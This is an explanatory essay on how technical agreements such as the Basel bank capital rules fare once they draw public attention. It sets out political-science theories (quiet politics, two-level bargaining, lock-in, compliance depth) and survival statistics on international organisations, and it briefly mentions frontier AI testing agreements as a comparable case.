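# What happens to quietly negotiated technical agreements when their subject becomes politically salient

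## Technical agreements, public attention and what counts as survival

A technical agreement is a rule, standard, method or shared finding that specialists mostly settle among themselves, with or without legal force. Radio engineers agree on frequencies this way, and central bankers agree on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Most such agreements are negotiated quietly, meaning that voters, mass media and party leaders take little notice. Many never draw wider attention. In other cases, the public begins to care years later, or an industry begins to add up what the rule costs. Officials then have to publicly defend a text that few people outside their profession had read.

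An agreement can be negotiated quietly without being secret. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the central bankers and supervisors who write international banking rules must put each draft standard out for public comment, normally for 90 days, and they generally publish the replies. Hardly anyone outside banking looks. American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football* describes technocrats who meet in Basel "usually with little fanfare or even notice". By contrast, reporters could not get into the Camp David talks of 1978, but everyone knew the talks were going on. A leak can sink a secret agreement, but a quiet one is already open to read, so it can be sunk once somebody with a reason to object reads it.

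Political salience is how much voters and politicians care about an issue compared with other issues. The comparison matters because attention is scarce and most technical subjects get little of it. In his book on corporate power, quoted in the review *Quiet politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper defined salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues".

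Politicisation is the process by which an issue becomes widely known and disputed, and parties or campaigns take it up. Zürn (2019), in *Politicization compared*, treats salience as one component of politicisation, along with how many people join the debate and how far apart their positions are. An earthquake can be highly salient with almost no politicisation, because people don't take opposing sides over it. Political entrepreneurs often drive the process. They are politicians or campaigners who gain by turning a neglected issue into a public dispute.

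Before an agreement's subject becomes politically salient, officials usually work under what scholars of European integration called a permissive consensus, in which the public leaves international cooperation to them because it is unaware of it and doesn't object. Zürn dates the visible end of this consensus in the European Union to the French and Dutch referendums that rejected the proposed European constitution. Until then, governments had taken public support for deeper integration for granted.

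Rising economic stakes are different from salience, though the two often occur together. Stakes are the money, market share or power that depend on a rule. They motivate firms and finance ministries, which may fight hard over a clause that no voter has heard of, whereas salience motivates voters and the politicians who need their votes. Either can rise without the other. A firm with enough at stake can also try to create salience by buying advertisements, so a public row may not have started with the public.

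### Legal forms and what it takes to leave them

Technical agreements come in several legal forms, and the cost of walking away differs a great deal between them.

| Form | Who commits | What leaving takes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, under international law, usually after ratification at home | Formal notice and a waiting period. If the text has no exit clause but still allows withdrawal, the general law of treaties sets at least twelve months' notice |
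| Soft law | States, agencies or companies, in writing but without legal force | No formal step. A party simply does less than it promised and puts up with criticism from the others |
| Technical standard | Whoever adopts it | Ceasing to use it, at the price of incompatibility. Where a statute or contract cites the standard, someone must change that too |
| Memorandum between agencies | The heads of the agencies | Usually a letter, or just no more meetings |
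| Company pledge | The company's management | A new version of a published policy, though laws against misleading customers or investors may limit the change |

The forms overlap. Some treaties contain an adjustment clause, which lets the parties tighten technical limits without ratifying a new treaty. This keeps the limits under specialists' control and the framework under diplomats'. Soft law can also become binding through domestic law. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, but its members commit to writing its standards into domestic law. A government doesn't have to notify the committee before departing from a standard, but to change the domestic rule that implements it, the government may need draft regulations, a comment period and recorded votes.

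### How researchers measure salience

The oldest measure of public attention is an open-ended survey question about the most important problem facing the country today. Pollsters have asked it for decades, so it is useful for comparing years. It measures attention to technical agreements poorly, because respondents name broad topics such as "the economy" rather than details such as "risk weights". It also doesn't separate how much an issue matters to people from how badly they think it is going, so they may care a lot about a rule that works well and never mention it.

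Media counts, the number of articles or broadcast minutes that mention a subject, can pick out a single agreement by name. They reflect what editors chose to run, and a trade newspaper's hundredth article on bank capital is weak evidence of what voters care about. Party manifestos show what politicians think is worth promising, but they appear only at elections and lag behind events. Legislative activity (bills, hearings, questions to ministers) moves faster, but it reflects pressure from lobbyists as well as constituents.

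These measures will often give different results for the same agreement. Many hearings with no movement in the polls suggest a fight among interested parties, a narrow form of politicisation with high stakes and low salience. This pattern is more common than a jump in all four measures.

### The outcome scale

One of five things can happen to a technical agreement once attention or stakes rise. The parties may strengthen it, with tighter limits, wider coverage or better enforcement. They may keep it working roughly as before. They may narrow it by cutting its scope or loosening some of its limits, while keeping a working core. It may be hollowed out, so that it keeps its form but no longer functions. Finally, the parties may abandon it.

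Formal survival, meaning that the text still exists and the parties still belong, is easy to check but misleading by itself. An agreement can survive with little effect. In 1997 a Dutch committee under a former chief executive wrote a voluntary code of corporate governance with forty recommendations, which companies essentially ignored, according to the review of Culpepper's book. The code did almost nothing, except that it suited managers who wanted to protect their defences against hostile takeovers. It drew little public attention throughout, so an agreement can lose its force without a public fight. A text may also disappear because the parties replaced it with a stronger one. Formal survival is even less reliable as a measure for soft law, since a party that has lost interest has no reason to go to the trouble of leaving.

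Placing a case on the scale requires stating what the agreement was for and comparing its present effect with a baseline. The choice of baseline can change where a case falls, as it does for the Basel rules.

### The Basel capital rules

Central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, takes decisions by consensus, and relies on a small secretariat staffed mostly by people on loan from members. In the early 1980s the Latin American debt crisis made the committee worry that the big international banks were running short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

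The result was the 1988 Basel Accord. By the Basel Committee's own account, it circulated a consultative paper in December 1987, the governors approved the system, and banks received it in July 1988. The accord called for banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Each loan or security counts at a percentage that reflects how risky it is, so a bank with $100 million of loans needs $8 million of capital if they count at full weight and $4 million if they count at 50%. By September 1993 the committee could confirm that the Group of Ten's internationally active banks met the minimum, and almost every country with such banks eventually introduced the system. The accord counts as kept on the scale, even though it was not a treaty and bound nobody.

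Later changes to the rules drew even less attention and, in hindsight, did more damage. The minimum capital ratio stayed at 8%, but banks gained more control over the risk calculations that determined how much capital they needed. From a 1996 amendment onward, they could use their own statistical models to calculate capital for trading risks, subject to conditions. Basel II, published in 2004 after almost six years of preparation and extensive consultation with the banks, extended the use of models to ordinary lending. Banks entered the 2008 crisis with too much borrowing and too little capital, and the committee later found a "worrying degree of variability" in how they calculated their risk-weighted assets. Basel II was not solely to blame, because American banks had barely begun to adopt it when the crisis hit. Still, the agreement can fairly be classed as partly hollowed out in the years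 before 2008, while the permissive consensus was intact.

The crisis made bank safety a matter for heads of government. In September 2010 the committee's oversight body announced higher minimum standards, and in November the G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul. The package, known as Basel III, required more and better capital, limited total borrowing regardless of risk weights, and set minimum holdings of liquid assets. A last instalment in 2017 included an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement below the result of a standard formula. This is a clear case of an agreement being strengthened, but it is harder to say whether public attention was the cause. The crisis raised salience, but it also showed the specialists that their rules had failed. The committee had seen the need to fix Basel II before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and central bankers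 had already written the design that the leaders endorsed.

The American fight began in July 2023, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed rules to put the 2017 instalment into effect. Regulators estimated that banks with at least $100 billion in assets would need 16% more capital and the eight largest 19% more. The banks campaigned publicly against the proposal. In November a non-profit called Center Forward, which does not have to disclose its donors, ran a commercial during a football game with nearly 20 million viewers. It warned of "unnecessary capital rules that will raise costs for everything we buy" without explaining how bank regulation works. Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official who saw the commercial, told a reporter that he had never known anyone to spend money to reach ordinary football viewers about a technical capital rule from Basel. S&P Global reported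 in January 2024 that manufacturers and legislators of both parties had also objected.

The rules certainly became politicised, but it is less clear that they became politically salient. The stakes for banks were enormous, and the advertisements were an attempt to turn those stakes into public attention. Advertisements show what sponsors will pay for attention, but they are much weaker evidence that the sponsors got it. The recorded opposition came mainly from banks, business groups and legislators, which fits a dispute with high stakes and moderate salience at most.

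It still worked. Michael Barr, then the Fed's top bank supervisor, pushed a softer version that would raise capital requirements for the biggest banks by 9%, according to Banking Dive, but neither version became final. In March 2026, under new leadership, the agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), these would implement "the final components of the Basel III agreement" and modestly lower capital overall.

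How far this departs from Basel depends on the baseline. Compared with existing American rules, the Basel part alone would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by 1.4%, according to Fed staff figures in Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026). But a smaller surcharge on the most systemically important banks (minus 3.8%) and changes to stress tests (a net minus 2.4%) would bring the overall change to a fall of 4.8%. Compared with the 2023 plan, this is a major retreat, but that plan went beyond the Basel minimum in places, so dropping it did not in itself breach the agreement.

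The relevant comparison for the agreement is between the American proposal and the 2017 Basel text. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr, by then an ordinary governor and the only one of seven to vote against the proposal, counted over 20 material downward deviations from that text. The worst he described concerns trading risk, where Basel uses the standard formula as a floor under the banks' own models and the proposal would use it as a cap. His successor as chief supervisor, Michelle Bowman, accepted that the proposal departs from Basel but called the deviations modest and said they deal with conditions specific to the United States.

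"Narrowed" best describes the American stage. The largest banks would still calculate their capital within a Basel framework, and that part of the package raises their requirements a little. The trading rules are closer to "hollowed out", because a minimum standard that has become a maximum no longer does the job its designers gave it. This verdict is provisional. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finish shortly, and Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) gave 10 December as the date of the board's vote on the final rules.

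The agreement has held up better elsewhere, though unevenly. According to the Basel Committee, the output floor and the revised rules on lending were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by October 2025, compared with nearly 40% for the revised trading rules. The low figure for trading rules cannot be a response to the American text, which came out five months later, but Freshfields link delays in the EU and Britain to uncertainty about Washington. Barr fears a "race to the bottom", and other jurisdictions may now imitate the United States. Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, that the Commission plans permanent changes to its own trading rules to keep a level playing field with the United States. The Basel Committee (2026) announced that its oversight body, meeting in March 2026, had reaffirmed that it expects every member to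 implement Basel III fully and consistently. A measure of formal survival alone would therefore miss what has happened to the agreement.

Since 2023, specialists have been settling comparable questions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time): how to test the models, which dangers to look for, and what a developer should do on finding one. Much of this work takes the form of soft law, memoranda and company pledges. Some of it comes from AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and usually have no power to regulate. These forms of agreement are the easiest to leave, and both the money at stake in AI and the public's interest in it are rising.

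## Theories of why attention breaks some agreements and strengthens others

Bank capital rules became stricter after the 2008 crisis drew public attention to them, but American regulators retreated after a paid campaign publicized the case against them in 2023. Political scientists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce either result, mostly to explain treaties, European integration or domestic business regulation. When applied to technical agreements, these theories differ on which ones attention should damage.

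### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, asked who writes the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can bring layoffs and undo bargains between managers and workers, but the public rarely pays attention to takeover rules. Parties and legislatures therefore mostly leave the rule-making to organised managers. Culpepper attributed the managers' success to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

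Companies understand complicated rules better than officials do, and a government that wants jobs and investment has a further reason to consult them. It passes the details to a committee of experts, some of whom work for companies or owe their seats to them. Politicians would win no votes by studying the result, so they accept it. If voters begin to care, ministers have to think about the next election and may not want to seem to favour business. Companies must then look for allies and persuade the public, like everyone else. Culpepper's summary is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

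Executive pay in Switzerland followed this path. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers could earn even when they had obviously failed. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006. Businesses opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

The predicted effect of attention on a technical agreement depends on who benefited from the original bargain. Where industry used its expertise to get lenient terms, attention should lead to stricter ones. The move from Basel II to the stricter Basel III fits this prediction. But where specialists imposed terms that industry disliked, firms had no such advantage to lose and may want more attention.

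Onoda and Benoit, in *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, found this reversal in pharmaceutical regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, using statistics on salience and about 150 interviews. When an agency knows more than the firms it regulates, or when neither side knows enough, firms have reason to seek public attention and regulators have reason to avoid it. The agencies that business could least influence in private were more vulnerable than others to political intervention once firms made a dispute public. The advertisement about bank capital during a football game looks like the same tactic.

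By 2021 a decade of populist politics had prompted revisions to the theory. In their introduction to a set of case studies, Morgan and Ibsen argue that people create salience and that it is not a fixed property of a subject. In a British poll of March 2014, only 13% of adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, but within a few years membership of the European Union was the defining issue in British politics. Scandals and crises can raise salience, and so can people who lost out from a quiet deal. In Denmark, employers and leading trade unions preferred to settle labour-market questions between themselves, but union members rejected some of these deals after the media and rival unionists publicised who would lose.

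Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, agrees only in part. He accepts that salience varies with political context, but maintains that voters in most places care about certain issues, such as immigration, trade, executive pay and income tax. If campaigners can make any subject salient, anyone with money and a motive can put any technical agreement at risk. If Culpepper is right, an obscure rule is at risk mainly when someone can tie it to a subject voters already care about, as the bank advertisement tried to do with consumer prices.

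The case studies also show that business can win noisy fights. Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that it would drive away investment. German banks campaigned publicly against European capital requirements and got them loosened after convincing other businesses and unions that the rules would make it harder for small firms to borrow. In the Brexit referendum, by contrast, large companies mostly warned against leaving, but some prominent businesspeople supported it, and the warnings failed. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that the outcome depends largely on whether business is united. This helps explain the American retreat on Basel, where manufacturers had joined the banks in objecting.

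Public anger may also leave a quiet bargain untouched. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned on nationalism and imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, but it kept its understandings with German carmakers, whose factories the country's growth depended on. Culpepper calls this influence structural power, meaning that a government accommodates firms whose investment it needs, whether or not they lobby. An agreement that protects such investment could survive a great deal of political attention.

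With these revisions, the theory predicts only that attention will strengthen rules that are lenient to industry when business is divided or discredited, and weaken strict rules when a united industry can persuade voters that they will bear the cost. If united industries repeatedly made that argument and lost, it would count against the theory.

### Two-level bargaining

Quiet politics concerns who wins within a country. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation between countries as a game at two tables. Each negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and has to satisfy legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other. A country's "win-set" contains every international deal that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no decision. Neither country can amend a deal alone, so an agreement is possible only where the two win-sets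 overlap.

Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, have to divide 100 radio channels along their border. Without a deal, both will transmit on all of them and interfere with each other. A's legislature will approve any deal that gives A at least 40 channels, and B's will approve any that gives B at least 45, so any split that gives A 40 to 55 channels can pass. The engineers propose 50 each, which both governments like.

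Then a broadcaster in B starts a campaign against "giving away our airwaves", and B's legislature raises its minimum to 55. It will now reject an even split, although both governments still want one. A deal is still possible if A accepts between 40 and 45 channels, in which case B gains from its legislature's higher minimum. If the campaign pushes B's minimum up to 65, A can get no more than 35, which its own legislature will reject, so no deal is possible and both countries put up with the interference.

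Attention tends to raise such minimums because it changes who takes part. The engineers know how much harm interference does, while people who join the dispute later may care less about that and more about how many channels go to a foreign country. Putnam argues more generally that politicisation often brings in groups who worry less about having no agreement, as seems to have happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s. He gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy.

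An agreement can also fail after negotiators reach it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection when a government means to keep its promise but cannot get it approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports for customs duty, but Congress refused to make the change. Putnam's concept of approval includes informal decisions and implementation as well as votes on treaties, so the Basel rules face approval each time a national regulator turns them into domestic law. American officials' failure to complete the 2023 plan looks at least partly involuntary. The 2026 proposal looks more like a choice, since the officials in charge defend its departures from the Basel text, but Putnam warns that outsiders may find it hard to tell voluntary from involuntary defection.

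Domestic disagreement can sometimes leave negotiators with more options than they would have in a united country. In an example of Putnam's, 45% of constituents want deal X and would rather have nothing than deal Y, while another 45% want Y and would rather have nothing than X. The remaining 10% prefer Y but would take either over nothing. Either deal can then win 55% support against no agreement. If instead 90% want X and would rather have nothing than Y, only X can pass.

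Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government, a minority supported the policy and used the bargain to overcome opponents. Deliberate attempts to widen the audience have been less successful in Putnam's account. Woodrow Wilson, for example, toured the United States in 1919 to win support for the Versailles Treaty and failed.

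Putnam's theory mainly explains how states reach agreements, so it has to be extended to cover those already in force. Opponents of a new deal can keep the status quo by blocking it. Once an agreement is in force, it is the status quo, and the same obstacles to approval can protect it if changing or leaving it requires a vote. The theory predicts that attention will do most damage to new agreements, amendments, and rules that need repeated approval at home. It should do less damage to limits that fall under an adjustment clause. If more demanding deals regularly passed hostile legislatures without side-payments or package deals to win the votes, that would be evidence against the theory.

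### Discontent, entrepreneurs and openings

Neither theory explains why the same international organisation can cause intense political conflict in one member country and almost none in another. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold coined the phrase "permissive consensus" in 1970 to describe European integration. *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), by Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, argued that a "constraining dissensus" had since replaced it. Elections and referendums had made voters' preferences decisive, and national identity shaped those preferences at least as much as economic interest did.

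Andrew Moravcsik, who explains integration as bargains between governments with economic interests, argues that politicisation has had little effect on policy outcomes. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us about the debate*, reply that radical nationalism has had a marked impact on the European Union. Moravcsik's view competes with every theory of attention, because it implies that changes in economic stakes should explain what happens to an agreement and that measuring public attention should add little to the explanation.

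De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021) take a middle position in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, arguing that attention can matter a great deal, but only under certain conditions. The first is discontent, which requires people to know about an instance of international cooperation and to disagree about it. Public opinion on such cooperation is ambivalent. In surveys across 23 countries in 2013, 68% agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to problems such as pollution, but only 37% thought their country should follow decisions their government disagreed with. This ambivalence leaves politicians plenty of room to shape what people conclude.

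A political entrepreneur then has to turn discontent into a dispute. Established parties usually avoid subjects that split their own supporters or annoy possible coalition partners. A party that keeps losing on the usual left-right issues risks less by raising such subjects and has more to gain. It can also choose whether to campaign on trade, immigration or loss of national control, because voters tend to see the three as one issue.

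Even a well-organised dispute may have little effect without an opening, such as an election that brings a sceptical government to power or a referendum on a treaty. Voting systems affect this in two ways. Proportional representation makes it easier for a new party to enter parliament, but coalition partners can then restrain it. Majority systems keep new parties out, but an entrepreneur who takes over an established party can do far more. Combining the amount of dispute with the presence or absence of an opening gives four scenarios:

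| | No opening to challenge cooperation | An opening to challenge cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little public dispute** | Permissive consensus: officials cooperate and few people notice, as with the World Meteorological Organization | Democratically legitimised cooperation: voters could reject it and choose to support it, as with Swiss membership of the United Nations |
| **Much public dispute** | Public discontent: opposition persists but changes little, as with Austrian opposition to the European Union | Challenged cooperation: voters or governments veto new commitments, demand exemptions or leave, as with Brexit |

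De Vries and colleagues consider permissive consensus by far the most common of the four. Most international institutions never attract enough attention to move out of it.

The Swiss case shows how a vote can settle a dispute. Neutrality had long made United Nations membership controversial, and 76% of voters rejected their government's proposal to join in 1986. A cross-party committee launched an initiative for a second vote in the late 1990s, and 54.6% voted in favour in 2002. Switzerland joined, the issue quickly lost salience, and the Swiss now widely accept membership. The case fits the table awkwardly, because dispute was high before the vote and fell only afterwards. The Cold War had also ended between the two votes, so the procedure alone did not change the result. Still, the losing side had had a say, which is hard to claim when officials have made an arrangement quietly.

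The effect of a challenge also depends on the challenger's leverage. When Dutch and French voters rejected the European constitution in 2005, the other members had to abandon it for a more modest treaty because it needed every member's consent. When Greek voters rejected the terms of a bailout in 2015, the other eurozone governments made Greece choose between austerity and leaving the currency, and its government accepted the terms. If members want to keep a powerful doubter in an agreement, concessions can preserve some cooperation but may encourage others to demand the same. A hard line discourages imitators but gives the political entrepreneur behind the challenge a grievance. The European Commission's planned changes to its trading-risk rules may be an early case of such imitation.

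The framework predicts that an agreement will be safe from the mass public if any one of discontent, an entrepreneur or an opening is missing. When all three coincide, a state with little leverage should get little, while one with a lot should obtain exemptions, narrower terms or an exit. The theory explains less when the pressure comes from companies. The American retreat on bank capital showed that an industry can weaken a technical agreement about its own business without mass discontent.

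### Reasons to expect persistence

Other theories start from the difficulty of replacing existing institutions. States that abandon an institution may have to repeat years of negotiation to get another, so they may keep a mediocre one. This argument is stronger if it refers to the effort of building a replacement rather than to sunk costs, as people often frame it, because money already spent is not by itself a good reason to continue.

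Lock-in also makes an agreement harder to abandon over time. Companies buy equipment that meets a standard, agencies train staff to apply it, and courts and contracts refer to it. These investments make sense because people expect the standard to last, and each one gives another party a reason to defend it. A technical agreement can thus gain supporters who had no part in negotiating it and might have preferred a different one at the start.

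Coordination agreements become more useful as more parties join. A country that leaves a shared frequency plan exposes its own broadcasters to interference, so it gains little even if nobody punishes it. This incentive protects rules whose main value lies in everyone doing the same thing. It protects limits on pollution or weapons much less, because each party may be better off if it alone exceeds the limit.

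Finally, international organisations employ people who want them to continue. When a secretariat has completed its original task, or governments have lost interest in it, its staff can look for new work to justify the budget, which may preserve the organisation but not its purpose. De Vries and colleagues warn that governments that hand decisions to technocrats to escape public dispute may end up with a "zombie" organisation that does very little, which is a hollowed-out agreement on the outcome scale.

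These mechanisms imply that old, widely used agreements with heavy investment behind them will withstand attention better than new ones, and that more agreements will formally survive than will continue to have an effect. But states have closed many international organisations, so persistence is at most a tendency. It should be weakest for company pledges and informal memoranda, which often have no secretariat and may require little specialised investment.

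### Agreements that required little

A good record of compliance may be weak evidence that an agreement is strong. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states mostly comply with regulatory treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that violations usually come from unclear texts, limited capacity or unexpected social and economic changes, and that advice and transparency work better than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply without enforcement but disputed the conclusions drawn from this.

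"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring one, despite having cut rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras may now play easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one that they expect to break.

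The depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, corresponds to musical difficulty. To show why depth matters, Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each is tempted to keep its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut deepens, this temptation grows faster than the shared benefit. Each country therefore complies only if cheating would set off a period of retaliation in which it would lose at least as much as it had gained.

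In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and how much the countries value the future. The more general result is that deeper cooperation needs stronger punishment whenever a party can gain by cheating.

Trade law developed roughly as the model suggests. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling and any retaliation go ahead unless every member objects.

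Rules on oil pollution from ships are closer to an ordinary technical agreement. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the equipment was expensive. Transparency partly explains this, because tanks are far easier to inspect than discharges at sea. Downs and colleagues acknowledge its role but argue that transparency worked because detection could lead to a penalty.

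Their measure of depth is a weak point in the argument because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. They estimate this from conditions at signing or from earlier trends, and both can mislead when technology or politics changes. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A state may keep a demanding agreement without any threat of punishment because the costs of complying have fallen.

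The cost of compliance can also rise. Because depth depends on what a party would otherwise do, an agreement can become deeper while its text stays the same. A limit that cost companies nothing when they accepted it may become expensive once a market opens up beyond it. Downs and colleagues' theory then predicts defection, even after perfect compliance, unless somebody can impose a penalty or the costs fall again. Lock-in theory predicts continued compliance, since a long record gives people time to invest in the rule. The two theories can be tested against each other only in cases where compliance became expensive.

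## Statistics on international organisations and experiments on public opinion

If lock-in is as strong as its theorists suppose, governments should rarely close an international organisation once they have built one. Most scholars of international relations assumed this was true, and few had counted the closures. In recent years, several political scientists have searched records going back to 1815 to see which organisations governments closed, merged or left to fade. These records are relevant to technical agreements because organisations administer many of them, though an organisation and an agreement are not the same thing. Researchers can also usually date the end of an organisation, which is much harder to do for a rule that people have gradually stopped following.

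### How survival analysis works

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled records of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average. Some 22% of them ended within a decade of their founding, and about half within two decades.

The average of 23 years understates how long organisations last, because it leaves out every organisation still running. Governments founded 24 of the 561 before 1900, and 11 of those were still operating in 2015, so each had lasted at least 115 years.

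Survival analysis uses this partial information. For each year of age, it calculates the share of organisations reaching that age that died during the year. If 200 organisations reach their tenth birthday and 4 die before their eleventh, the risk at that age (the "hazard") is 2%. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives the share expected to reach a given age. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied the method to a sample of 150 organisations and estimated a median survival time of about 65 years.

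To find out why some die sooner than others, researchers mostly use a Cox model. It treats an organisation's risk in a given year as a baseline, which can rise or fall with age in any pattern, multiplied by a factor for each of its features:

risk at age *t* = baseline risk at age *t* × e^*b*

Here *b* is the model's estimated coefficient for a feature such as a technical mandate. A coefficient of zero leaves the risk unchanged, −0.7 roughly halves it, and +0.7 roughly doubles it.

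### Which organisations die

*What kills international organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2019) finds that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause of organisations' deaths, and that well-established organisations with many members and technical mandates survive better than others. Deaths in its data cluster around the two world wars, decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Security organisations face the highest risk and usually end without a successor. When a technical organisation dies, another body often takes over its work.

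The First World War is the closest these data come to a sudden rise in political stakes. Of the 47 intergovernmental organisations operating on the eve of the war, 31 were still functioning after 1929. Technical ones, such as the telegraph and postal unions, did best, though the numbers are too small for much confidence. One technical survivor was a conference that governments set up in 1882 to standardise railway equipment so that rolling stock could cross borders. Armies then began to mobilise by train. The conference outlived the war and even gained members, but Germany and France fought for control of it, and it was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. It counts as surviving in the statistics for those 24 years, but on the outcome scale it was hollowed out.

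Debre and Dijkstra, by contrast, conclude in their summary that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of an organisation's death. By 2014, 36 organisations in their sample had died, 16 had been replaced, 9 had joined another body and 89 were still alive. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff rarely died, whatever wars, recessions or disagreements their members went through. The full results also show, however, that single-task organisations became more likely to die as they aged, compared with general-purpose ones, and that those with majority voting had a high risk of death in roughly their first ten years and a lower one later.

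The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39% includes organisations that merged or had a successor. If Debre and Dijkstra had counted these too, their figure would have been 41%. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's models leave out staff size, while Debre and Dijkstra's main models do not separate technical bodies from others. Debre and Dijkstra also had only 36 deaths to explain, so their study could easily miss a moderate effect. Their finding of an "only significant predictor" therefore falls well short of showing that the other features don't matter.

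The finding about staff also has problems. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and they classed a secretariat as small where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. They may therefore have misclassified some large organisations as small, which would exaggerate the effect because most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Governments also give big secretariats to organisations they value, and those might survive with fewer staff. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this last possibility and claim only an association.

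Only four organisations with large secretariats in their sample died. Three of them (the League of Nations, the commission that oversaw the occupied Rhineland, and the Soviet bloc's economic council) fell to German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, was an early attempt at international cooperation on computing and died without any such upheaval. Its policy area changed quickly, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, competed with it for the work.

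Debre and Dijkstra also tested whether flexible treaties last longer. They found that clauses on amendment, expiry and withdrawal had no effect on survival, and neither did loosely worded mandates. This is weak evidence against adjustment clauses, because they are far more specific than a general right to amend a founding treaty, and because about three-quarters of the organisations had amendment and withdrawal provisions, which left little variation to study.

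### When members leave

International organisations usually survive the withdrawal of a member state, though commentators often predict otherwise. When South Africa announced in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, journalists asked whether the court was finished, and some scholars expected Brexit to bring down the European Union. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examines 532 organisations, 136 of which had died by 2014. States announced more than 400 withdrawals between 1913 and 2022. About 13% of withdrawals were followed, however much later, by the death of the organisation, and only 7% of deaths came after a withdrawal. In 40% of cases the departing state later rejoined.

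In their models, an organisation's risk of death does not change significantly when an ordinary member leaves, but it is much higher after a founding member does. They again find that technical bodies die less often than economic ones, this time without counting replacements and mergers as deaths. The table converts the two studies' published coefficients into multiples of the yearly risk of death, each with its statistically plausible range.

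| Comparison | Risk of death multiplied by | Plausible range (95%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or scientific mandate, against economic | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.90 | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas |
| Security mandate, against economic | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.3 | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas |
| More than 50 staff, against fewer (since 1945) | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 | Debre and Dijkstra |
| Any member announced its exit the year before | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas |
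| A founding member announced its exit the year before | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas |

The central figures matter less than the ranges, which are too wide to rule out a serious effect. An ordinary exit might cut the risk of death by more than half or raise it sixfold. The data do show that death in the following year is rare either way, since only 0.7% of organisations die in an average year.

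The result for several members leaving at once is no firmer. An earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that an organisation's risk of death rose with the share of members that left, but the published article finds no significant relationship. Because the conclusion changed between versions, it shouldn't carry much weight in either direction.

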